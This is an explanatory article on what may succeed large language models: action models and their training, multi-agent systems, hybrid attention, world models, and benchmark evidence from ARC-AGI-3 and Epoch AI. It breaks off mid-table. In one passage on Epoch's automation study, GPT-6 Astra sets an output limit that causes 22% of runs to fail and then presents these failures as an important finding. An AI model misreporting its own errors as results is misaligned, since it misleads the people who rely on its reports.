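# What may follow large language models: action models, multi-agent systems and how their future is forecast

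## What is a large language model, and what would count as a successor?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, and further training makes its answers useful to people. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Almost all LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

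Several other designs might take over the leading role that LLMs have now. Action models output clicks, commands or robot movements instead of prose. Multi-agent systems divide a task among several cooperating models. Some networks replace all or part of attention, the transformer's central operation. World models learn to predict how a situation will change. These designs change different parts of an AI system, so a future system could combine all of them.

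### How a language model works

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) gives a vocabulary size of 262,144 entries for one Google DeepMind model. The network uses the tokens so far to compute each entry's probability of coming next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 runs.

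The mathematics behind this is the chain rule of probability. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses it to write the probability of a whole sequence of tokens x₀ to xₙ as a product:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · p(x₂ | x₀, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Next-token prediction means learning these factors.

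A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, often several dozen. Each block has two main parts, as ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains. An attention layer determines which earlier words matter for the next one, and the other part processes each position separately.

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In "The jacket was too small, so she sent it back", this lets the model draw heavily on "jacket" when it processes "it". Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building these models, gives the operation in *Beyond Standard LLMs* as softmax(QKᵀ)V, leaving out a scaling factor. Q, K and V hold the queries,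 keys and values of all n tokens, and QKᵀ is an n-by-n table of match scores. The computation attention requires therefore grows with the square of the text's length, which is the main reason engineers look for substitutes.

A new network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start out random, and training sets them in stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents the full sequence for an open model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token. The first stage, pretraining, used 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. During pretraining, the network receives real text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give the token that came next a higher probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token. Further rounds of the same kind follow, on science and reasoning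 material and on longer texts.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of good example answers, and Instella's developers followed it with training on pairs of better and worse answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and code, as the most important development of that year. It produced the "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer but are still LLMs. Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed, and nothing a user types changes them.

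The word "language" now describes these models' output better than their input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) accepts text, images, audio and video, up to a million tokens in total, but outputs only text.

### From a model to an agent

A large language model only outputs text, so to get work done, developers run it in a loop with a program that can act on its output. The result is an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command that prints a file. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the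 end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message to the user with no further tool call.

With such a loop, an agent can turn a request to fix failing tests into a chain of steps. In the example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The model only emits tokens, and the harness acts on them.

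A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together. When a conversation grows too long, Codex and Claude Code replace it with a shorter summary. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summary may leave out detailed instructions from early in the session.

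### Three levels at which a successor can differ

The lowest level is the network, which determines how information mixes inside the model. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds leading open models of 2024 and 2025 structurally similar to GPT-2, from 2019. Some developers now make larger changes. Raschka's *Hybrid attention* describes a 60-layer model from the Qwen3.5 family in which three out of every four layers keep a compact running memory. The other 15 layers still use attention, which compares all tokens with one another. The model still predicts the next token, and a user could not detect the change from a chat.

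The next level is what the model is trained to output, which a developer can change while leaving the network nearly as it was. For example, DiffusionGemma, the model with the 262,144-token vocabulary, builds on an ordinary LLM, Gemma 4. But according to NVIDIA, it generates text in blocks of 256 tokens in parallel, starting from placeholders and filling them in over several passes. It is still a transformer, though each position in a block can also draw on later positions.

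The top level is the system, which covers how many models run, which tools and stored notes they use, and how they exchange information. One model with twenty tools is still a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as one with several LLM-based agents that communicate.

The main candidates fall on these levels as follows.

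| Candidate | Level | What changes | What can stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention replacement | Network | Cheaper layers take over some or all of the work of attention | Next-token prediction, the agent loop |
| Action model | Training and outputs | The model learns to emit clicks, function calls or motor commands | The transformer, the agent loop |
| Multi-agent system | System | Several agents divide a task and exchange results | The models themselves |
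| World model | Training and outputs, often the network too | The model learns to predict how a situation changes | The agent loop |

World models fit the scheme least neatly, partly because, as Zhu complains, the term has no settled meaning. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues that it names a class of models rather than a particular network, each defined by a set of possible states, a set of actions and a rule for which state follows which action. Under that definition an LLM is already a very narrow world model, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the rule is to append that token. But people who call for world models want training on records of a situation, an action and the situation that followed, and many also want a network better suited to continuous quantities such as position and speed. The new network may be unnecessary because,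 as Zhu points out, next-token prediction can teach one model both to choose actions and to predict their results if developers write observations and actions as tokens.

### One purchase, three designs

A Microsoft team that trained an early action model explained the idea with the example of a user who wants to buy a jacket online (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Large Action Models*).

A text-only model can answer with a detailed plan that covers what to look for, how to choose a size and how to check out. The user then opens the shop's website and does all of it by hand.

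An action model receives the same request together with a description or picture of the web page, and outputs an action, such as a click on the search box. The harness carries out the click and returns the changed page, and the model outputs the next action. The later actions are to type "waterproof jacket", open the second result, select medium and go to the checkout, where the order is placed. Mistakes are also more serious, because a wrong click can buy the wrong jacket, whereas a wrong sentence in a plan does no harm until somebody follows it.

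A multi-agent system would divide the errand. One agent, the orchestrator, might start three sub-agents that search different shops at the same time. Each sub-agent works in its own context window and returns a short summary, so the dozens of pages it opens don't fill the orchestrator's prompt. The orchestrator compares the three offers and either places the order or hands that step to another agent.

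All three versions could run on the same transformer, and in each the model generates one token at a time. Wang and colleagues say that developers often build action models on top of LLMs. Replacing the transformer with a hybrid network would change none of the steps, though a long session would use less memory. A world model could add a step before the risky ones, by predicting what page would appear if the agent clicked "place order".

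The contrast between text-only models and action models was also sharper in 2024 than it is now. Developers have since trained general LLMs to use tools, and such a model can attempt the purchase too if it is given a browser and run in a loop. It differs from an action model mostly in how much of its training consisted of actions.

### Why "architecture" causes confusion

People in this debate use the word "architecture" for all three levels. Raschka's comparisons of LLM architectures are about layers inside the network. Kim and colleagues compare five "architectures" that are ways of arranging agents, all running on existing LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. "Hybrid" can likewise mean a network that mixes attention with layers that need less computation, or a group of agents that mixes central control with direct messages between members.

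Many disagreements about the future of LLMs come from confusing the levels. At the end of 2025, Raschka predicted that the best models would remain transformers for at least a couple more years. Wang and colleagues had called action models a "fundamental shift" away from language processing. Both can be right, because a transformer can output actions. Similarly, someone who expects agents to replace LLMs and someone who objects that agents are LLMs may agree on the facts.

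The levels also matter for explaining why a system performs well. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka observes that people tend to treat the model, its reasoning and the finished product as one thing. He suspects, while calling this speculation, that a leading open model in a similar harness could match the best commercial coding agents of early 2026. If he is right, some of the advantage people attribute to better models comes from the software around them.

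### What successors are expected to add

Proponents of the various designs hope for five capabilities above all:

- Acting: an action model should carry a task through to its result, where a text model stops at advice.
- Working in parallel: several agents can deal with separate parts of a task at once, which saves time and keeps each agent's prompt short.
- Longer memory: layers with a memory of fixed size should let a model follow very long documents and sessions without needing more memory for every token.
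- Learning after training: researchers want models that take in new knowledge without a full retraining, but so far a model that learns new material tends to forget some of the old.
- Physical skill: a model that controls a robot arm has to output movements, for example six numbers for the position and angle of the hand and one for the grip, and it has to cope with how objects respond.

Some of these do not strictly require a new kind of model. Claude Code, for instance, saves notes about a user's preferences and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. The agent then behaves as if it had learned something, although the model's parameters have not changed.

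## Why do some researchers expect language models to be replaced?

AI companies have improved language models largely by scaling, which means training bigger networks on more data with more computation. Several prominent researchers doubt that scaling will lead to human-level intelligence, and some have left leading laboratories to develop other designs.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the most outspoken of these researchers. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called the industry's expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". By then his new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to develop world models. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, takes a milder view. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as calling 2020 to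 2025 the age of scaling, after which "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

Jerry Tworek pushed for large-scale reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and in 2024 he thought it might produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, by 2025. He no longer thinks the method is enough. He and Rohan Anil, a leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation to look for a model that keeps learning while it is being used, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026).

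People in this dispute often conflate the claim that LLMs will stop improving with the claim that a different design will overtake them. LLMs could keep improving and still be overtaken by a design that learns faster, or they could stall with nothing better available. Both claims could also be false, and LLMs might reach AGI before any alternative is ready.

### Compounding error

LeCun's best-known technical argument concerns the way LLMs write one token at a time, which engineers call autoregressive generation. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer off every correct path. If e is the same for every token, errors are independent and no later token can repair one, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

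P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about a 0.004% chance of a correct answer. The chance falls to half after about 69 tokens. Training can lower e, but LeCun argues in a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* that it cannot eliminate the problem. At e = 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer is correct only about 0.005% of the time. His remedy is a model that is fluent but not autoregressive. He was still making this argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

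The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. The argument assumes that errors occur at a constant rate, are independent and cannot be recovered from, according to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026). *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. Without it, longer answers need not be less accurate. Suppose a model misreads one question in a hundred, gets every token of those answers wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its average error rate per token is still 1%, but 99% of its answers are correct, however long they are.

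Recovery makes even more difference. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model in which the text is either on track or off track and can move both ways. Let r be the chance, at each token, that a text which has gone wrong returns to a correct path. Over a long text, the probability of being on track settles at

r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and an assumed r of 0.1, that is about 91%, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or a million. LeCun's formula gives the probability that every token is right, while this one gives the probability that the text ends up right. The second is usually what matters for a reasoning model. As a commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out, such a model can write down a wrong intermediate result, notice the mistake and still give the right answer.

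Outside checks raise r further. A coding agent runs tests, and a mathematical agent can submit each step to Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If each line of the longer version had carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of a permanent error, the chance of a valid proof would have been about 3 in 100 million.

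The argument still partly holds where nobody checks the work or where an action can't be undone. An agent that has bought the wrong jacket can't fix the purchase by writing more tokens. But this risk is a reason to build in checks, and it applies to any system that acts in steps. LeCun's remedy doesn't require abandoning language models either, since some, such as DiffusionGemma, already write in blocks.

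### Sample efficiency

People learn many skills from little practice. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a Florida driver's license, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the journalist drove 1,500 miles, so Waymo's road mileage is over 130,000 times as great. Language models also learn from far more data than people do. Instella-MoE's first training stage used 7.1 trillion tokens, which would take a person roughly 40,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

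The driving comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. A sixteen-year-old has spent sixteen years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do, and Waymo's total keeps growing with every trip, so it is not the minimum the system needed. Waymo's driver is also not an LLM, so its heavy use of data is evidence about current machine learning in general. A world model trained by similar methods could have the same weakness.

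It also matters whether one counts the experience a model needs in training or the experience it needs afterwards to master something new. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, measures the second. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished.

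ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions needed, even after machines could finish the games. So a model that needed an enormous amount of training can learn a new task from less experience than a typical person, at least in small, rule-bound worlds.

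The score depends on the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% at the model's release in September 2026. ARC Prize obtained the same score with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The best score with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, was 62.7%. ARC Prize does not regard either result as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

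### Fixed parameters

Tworek's main objection is that an LLM's parameters stay fixed once training ends. When a deployed model fails at something new, people collect examples of the failure, add them to the training data and release another version. In his view, this means the laboratory is learning rather than the model. He argues that reinforcement learning has not changed this, because researchers choose training tasks for the abilities they want and then test the model on similar tasks. Test scores rise, but users bring vaguer problems in combinations that nobody trained for.

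A model can already adapt after release in two ways, but Tworek finds both inadequate, according to 机器之心. It can use new information in its prompt, but it may lose that information when the harness shortens the conversation or the user starts a new one. Developers can also keep fine-tuning its parameters on new data, but this takes many examples and a lot of computation, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities. Core Automation wants to build the learning procedure into the network itself, so that the model can update from a few examples without forgetting. Its founders are open to keeping the transformer.

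*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested how well models learn from practice using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. Agents received the rulebook and a database of the cards, could take notes, and played the same part of the game up to 30 times. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the agents had good reason to experiment early, but they tried few of the available card decks. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement and stayed far below an experienced human player, who reached 20 of 21 objectives.

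Giving the agents an expert's strategy guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, and Epoch later found a larger gain with more specific instructions. The models could use good advice in the prompt but did not work it out from their own games. This weakens the argument that saved notes can replace changes to a model's parameters, although notes are getting better. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows in Codex and search earlier parts of a session.

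Astra also did much better at the game. According to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (October 2026), it got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. Finding such a card is a real success, but a game that can be won with one card is a poor test of gradual learning.

### Text as a record of the world

LeCun also argues that a system has to learn from images, video, audio and other noisy data to understand the world, and that LLM developers tend to neglect these sources. An LLM may have been trained on every book about driving and still be unable to drive. His alternative, a joint-embedding design, predicts compressed descriptions of a scene instead of words or pixels.

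This objection was stronger when LLMs handled only text. Many now accept images, audio and video, and some can control machines. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 had robots solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and that it is better at controlling robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 outperformed most systems built specifically for robots. LeCun may still be right that text alone is a poor record of the world, but this result suggests that developers can make a lot of progress by adding other data to a general model.

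ARC-AGI-3 offers evidence on a related claim, that models trained on next-token prediction have no model of how situations change. In its notes on the games, Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a program to predict how the guards would move in one maze game and another to check its predictions against what happened. This method suits games with a few objects and exact rules, but a crumpled shirt or a glass of water is much harder to describe in symbols.

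### Scaling and real work

The claim that LLMs are about to stop improving has little support so far. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% only months later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar jump on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

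These gains do not show that size alone is enough. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the harness accounts for a large part of its ARC-AGI-3 score. This fits fairly well with Sutskever's expectation that new ideas will matter alongside big computers.

Success on tests has also not carried over fully to ordinary work. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested whether six models could do its staff's jobs, using 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders compared each result with a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision.

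Many of the mistakes were errors of judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Both did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November, which included these two newer models. Again, none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. This is partly because of how the tasks were chosen, since a study that drops tasks once models can do them will mostly record failures on the rest. Epoch had removed basic chart-making from the study because Fable 5.1 usually gets such charts right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates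 that step.

The Remote Labor Index similarly shows that AI agents still fail at most freelance projects, though the share they complete has grown sixfold. The index counts a project as completed when the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

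The progress of LLMs and their failures at work can't show whether another design will overtake them. A rival would have to do better on the same tasks, or do as well with less data or computation. Transformer describes some alternatives as still largely theoretical, although world models already generate realistic images and help train self-driving cars.

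## What is a large action model, and how is one trained?

Large action models output clicks, function calls or motor commands instead of prose. The best-documented ones are LLMs that developers trained further on records of tasks and the actions that completed them. Companies have also used the name more loosely, including for a whole system of tools and for a handheld gadget.

### Where the term came from

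The startup Adept presented an early action model in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. *ACT-1* (2022) describes "a large-scale Transformer trained to use digital tools". A browser extension gave the model a custom rendering of the current web page, and the model clicked, typed or scrolled in response. In one demonstration, a one-sentence request replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce's sales software. Adept sped up its videos and admitted that the system needed to be faster.

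Adept called ACT-1 an "action transformer". Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist, used the phrase "large action model" in an essay that Data Science Central dates to 2023. In *What Are Large Action Models (LAMs)?*, Savarese described extending LLMs into agents as the new trend. At that point the term described a system at least as much as a model. His example was a request to email customers about a new chocolate and give the first 100 buyers free shipping. He wrote that an LLM would struggle to do this alone, but that a combination of LLMs, other agents, tools and customer data could do it.

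Another startup, Rabbit, brought the term to a wider public in January 2024 with the r1, a device about half the size of an iPhone. According to the company's description, relayed by Michigan Public (2024), the r1 combined a language model with a "large action model" that learned how people use websites and apps and then imitated them, so that it could order dinner, call an Uber and book a family's vacation. *You don't need an AI assistant in a box* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the $199 device worked with only four services at launch: Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney. Gizmodo's reviewer managed to order food, but the first attempt to call an Uber got both the pickup point and the destination wrong, and getting Midjourney to work took a day of troubleshooting with Rabbit's staff.

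Rabbit later explained that the r1's action model ran on the company's servers and sent commands to ordinary web apps through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser from a program. Rabbit added that a state machine, a fixed set of rules for moving from one screen to the next, could operate most functions of most consumer apps. It presented this as the stable and efficient alternative to neural networks, which are more general but slower and less reliable. The explanation does not make clear how much of the r1's behavior came from a learned model and how much from rules.

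Rabbit has since moved toward general agents. According to eWeek's *Rabbit’s New Android AI Agent Shows Promise* (2025), Rabbit's engineers demonstrated an agent that operated Android apps, though they ran it from a laptop and a tablet instead of the r1. In 2026 Rabbit introduced an agent for controlling a computer by voice.

Salesforce released a family of action models called xLAM in September 2024, and Microsoft's team published its own training recipe that December. A revised version of the Microsoft paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2025.

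### From a written plan to a click

Wang and colleagues at Microsoft started with Mistral-7B, an ordinary LLM with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it to operate Microsoft Word. They had no human demonstrations. They first collected written instructions, then converted some of them into actions Word could execute.

The instructions came from software documentation, the how-to site WikiHow and Bing searches. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, turned this material into 29,182 pairs, each with a task and a step-by-step plan. It then wrote harder variants, which brought the total to 76,672 pairs. For example, it changed "Create a drop-down list in Excel" into a request for a second list whose options depend on the choice in the first.

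A plan of this kind is still only advice. The instruction to highlight text in Word became an executed action as follows:

1. The plan has two steps, to select the text and to click the highlight button. It does not specify a document or any particular words.
2. A program picks a suitable Word file from a set of templates, and GPT-4 fills in the missing details. The task is now to highlight "Hello World" in template.doc. GPT-4 also writes two actions, a call to a function named select_text and a call to click_input, with "Highlight" as the target and a single left click as the method.
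3. The program looks for the target among the buttons and menus that are actually on the screen. It finds "Text Highlight Color", which has the number 37, and enters that number in the action.
4. The program selects the words, clicks control 37 and saves a screenshot after each step. If an action fails, it discards the whole task.
5. GPT-4o compares the screenshots and the document's underlying file before and after, and judges whether the task is complete. The team kept only the cases in which it answered "yes".

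Each record that is kept is a trajectory, a sequence of situations and the action taken in each. The team made about 50,000 GPT-4o calls to produce and check this data, which cost roughly $2,500. They estimated that human annotators would have cost more than $20,000.

After training, the model writes such actions itself. A Windows interface called UI Automation supplies a numbered list of the controls on the screen. The model reads the list and outputs a control number, a function and its inputs, all as text. The harness, UFO, then performs the action. The model never receives a picture of the screen.

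### Four phases of training

The team trained the model in four phases and tested the result of each on 435 Word tasks.

| Phase | Data | Method | Tasks correct in the offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans | 76,672 task and plan pairs | Fine-tuning | 35.6% |
| 2. Imitation | 2,192 successful GPT-4o trajectories, 435 of them reserved for testing | Fine-tuning | 76.8% |
| 3. Exploration | The GPT-4o successes plus 496 of the model's own | Fine-tuning | 79.3% |
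| 4. Reward | 1,788 failed attempts | Offline reinforcement learning | 81.2% |

**Plans.** In phase 1, the model learns to write the plan for a given task. Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the reference answers:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ CE(P̂ᵢ, Pᵢ)

Here θ is the set of model parameters, N is the number of tasks, Pᵢ is the reference plan for task i, P̂ᵢ is the model's predicted plan, and Σᵢ sums over all tasks. CE is the cross-entropy, which is based on the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct token. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much narrower body of text.

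Wang and colleagues report in the December 2024 version of their paper that this phase raised Mistral-7B's success rate on 15,334 planning tasks from 0.0% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4o. The original model's score of zero suggests that it failed to answer in the expected form, not merely that it lacked information about Windows software.

**Imitation.** Phase 2 teaches the model to act, by having it copy GPT-4o's successful trajectories one step at a time:

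L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ CE(LAMθ(sₜ), aₜ)

N is now the number of trajectories, and the inner sum Σₜ runs over the steps of trajectory i. The state sₜ is everything the model receives at step t: the request, the controls on the screen, the contents of the document, and the earlier actions and plans. The action aₜ recorded in the trajectory at that step consists of a short written thought, the control, the function, its inputs and a status of "continue" or "finish". LAMθ(sₜ) is the model's prediction of that action. Since the action is text, the cross-entropy is calculated the same way as for plans.

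The 1,757 training trajectories averaged just over two steps each (3,959 in total), so the tasks were short. This phase still produced by far the largest gain, from 35.6% to 76.8%.

**Exploration.** A model trained only to imitate GPT-4o has no examples of how to solve problems that GPT-4o could not. In phase 3, the team therefore gave the model 2,284 tasks that GPT-4o had failed. At each step, the model received the state of the application, wrote out its reasoning and took an action. It completed 496 of the tasks (22%). The team added the successful trajectories to the earlier ones and fine-tuned the model again with the same loss.

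**Reward.** The other 1,788 attempts had failed, and phase 4 makes use of them. The team first built a reward model, a copy of the phase 3 model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for an action. Every step of a successful trajectory received the label +1, and every step of a failed one received −1. Training minimized the mean squared error:

L(φ) = average of (RM(sₜ, aₜ; φ) − rₜ)²

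RM is the reward model's score for action aₜ in state sₜ, φ stands for the model's parameters, and rₜ is the label. The labels are crude because if the action model selects the right words and then clicks the wrong button, the correct selection is also labeled −1. The reward model can partly compensate, because similar selections also occur in successful trajectories.

The team then adjusted the action model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran it offline, meaning that the model learned from the stored attempts and did not operate Word during this phase. PPO maximizes the following quantity, which the paper labels a loss:

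J(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρₜ · Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ )

ρₜ = LAMθ(aₜ | sₜ) / LAMθ_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The ratio ρₜ is the probability the model now gives to the stored action divided by the probability it gave before the update. The advantage Âₜ, which the team derived from the reward model's scores, estimates how much better the action was than the model's usual choice in that state. Training makes the action more probable if Âₜ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

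The remaining parts of the formula prevent a few misleading scores from changing the model drastically. The function clip holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, and min takes the lower of the two products. If ε is 0.2, raising a good action's probability from 10% to 12% improves J, but raising it further does not. Lowering a bad action's probability from 10% improves J only until it reaches 8%.

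### How well it worked

In the offline test, the model receives the stored state at each step and must match the stored action. A task counts as correct only if every step is correct. The final action model got 81.2% of tasks right, while text-only GPT-4o got 67.2%. Two reasoning models that Wang and colleagues added in the journal version, o1-mini and DeepSeek R1, did worse than GPT-4o, with 64.6% and 55.2%.

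Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. Exploration added 2.5 percentage points and reward training added 1.9, or about 11 and 8 of the 435 tasks, so chance could explain part of either gain.

The test also favored the action model, which had trained on trajectories from the same pipeline. GPT-4o had no special preparation and lost credit whenever it reached the right result by a different route. Wang and colleagues respond that most tasks in Word have one standard route. The training and test data may also have overlapped. The team states that the model never saw the test tasks in training, but it reports 2,688 trajectories in the phase 3 data, which equals the 496 new successes plus all 2,192 from GPT-4o, including the 435 reserved for testing.

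A live test, in which the models operated Word through UFO, avoids the problem of alternative routes. It used the same 435 requests.

| | Action model | GPT-4o, text only | GPT-4o with screenshots | GPT-4o mini, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 71.0% | 63.0% | 75.5% | 57.8% |
| Average time per task | 30 seconds | 86 seconds | 96 seconds | 35 seconds |

Given the same text, the small, specialized action model outperformed the larger, general-purpose GPT-4o. But GPT-4o did better when it was given images of the screen, so better input made up for its lack of specialized training. The action model's speed is probably due largely to its small size, since GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model, was almost as fast.

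GPT-4o also judged whether each live task had succeeded. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 results, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's in 91% of cases. That agreement is respectable, but the 9% disagreement rate exceeds the gaps between the models, which are 8 and 4.5 points. The errors would matter most if GPT-4o judged one model more leniently than another.

The action model's mistakes were often simple. When asked for a word count, it opened the right tab but stopped before clicking "Word Count". When a request specified A4 paper and a font size of 11, it checked neither and went straight to the count. It also confused controls that looked alike.

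All these figures are for one application, and Wang and colleagues warn that changes to an application's interface can break such a model. The comparison is also dated, because GPT-4o is several generations old and current general models can operate whole desktops, an ability that later benchmarks measure.

### Function calling

Clicking through an interface made for people is slow, and a program can often get the same result directly. In function calling, the model makes tool calls like Codex's, choosing from a list that gives each function's name, description and inputs.

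Salesforce's *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* gives the example of a sales representative who asks an assistant to cancel an order. An agent that works through the screen would have to open the order system, search for the order and find the right button. With function calling, the model could output something like cancel_order(order_id="4821"), and the order system would cancel the order. This takes fewer steps and avoids the risk of misreading a button, but it only works if somebody has built the function, whereas clicking works on almost any software that a person can use.

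The two forms overlap in practice. Microsoft's click_input is itself a function that takes a control on the screen as its input. A call to cancel_order means the same thing whatever is on the screen, but "click control 37" is useful only while control 37 is the highlight button.

Salesforce designed xLAM mainly for function calling. The models range from 1 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, to a version based on Mixtral 8x22B, a much larger open LLM. The training data for the smallest model drew on 3,673 working APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. To check the data, Salesforce verified its format, ran the functions, and assessed whether the meaning was right. In 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the much larger GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on a public function-calling leaderboard.

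*ActionStudio* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Salesforce prepares such training data. Researchers convert trajectories from many sources into one format, which holds the instruction, the available tools, and the conversation with every tool call and its result. An LLM then scores each trajectory for errors and invented details, agreeing with human judges about 70% of the time. A program splits the remaining trajectories into turns. In each training example, the input is the conversation up to that point and the target is the next reply or function call.

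The team fine-tuned several open LLMs on this data and compared them with the originals on two benchmarks. One was NexusRaven, a set of 318 requests involving 65 APIs, and the other was Salesforce's own set of customer-service and sales tasks. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a model's calls that are right with the share of required calls it makes. A perfect score is 1.

| Original model | NexusRaven F1, before and after | Salesforce function-call accuracy, before and after |
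|---|---|---|
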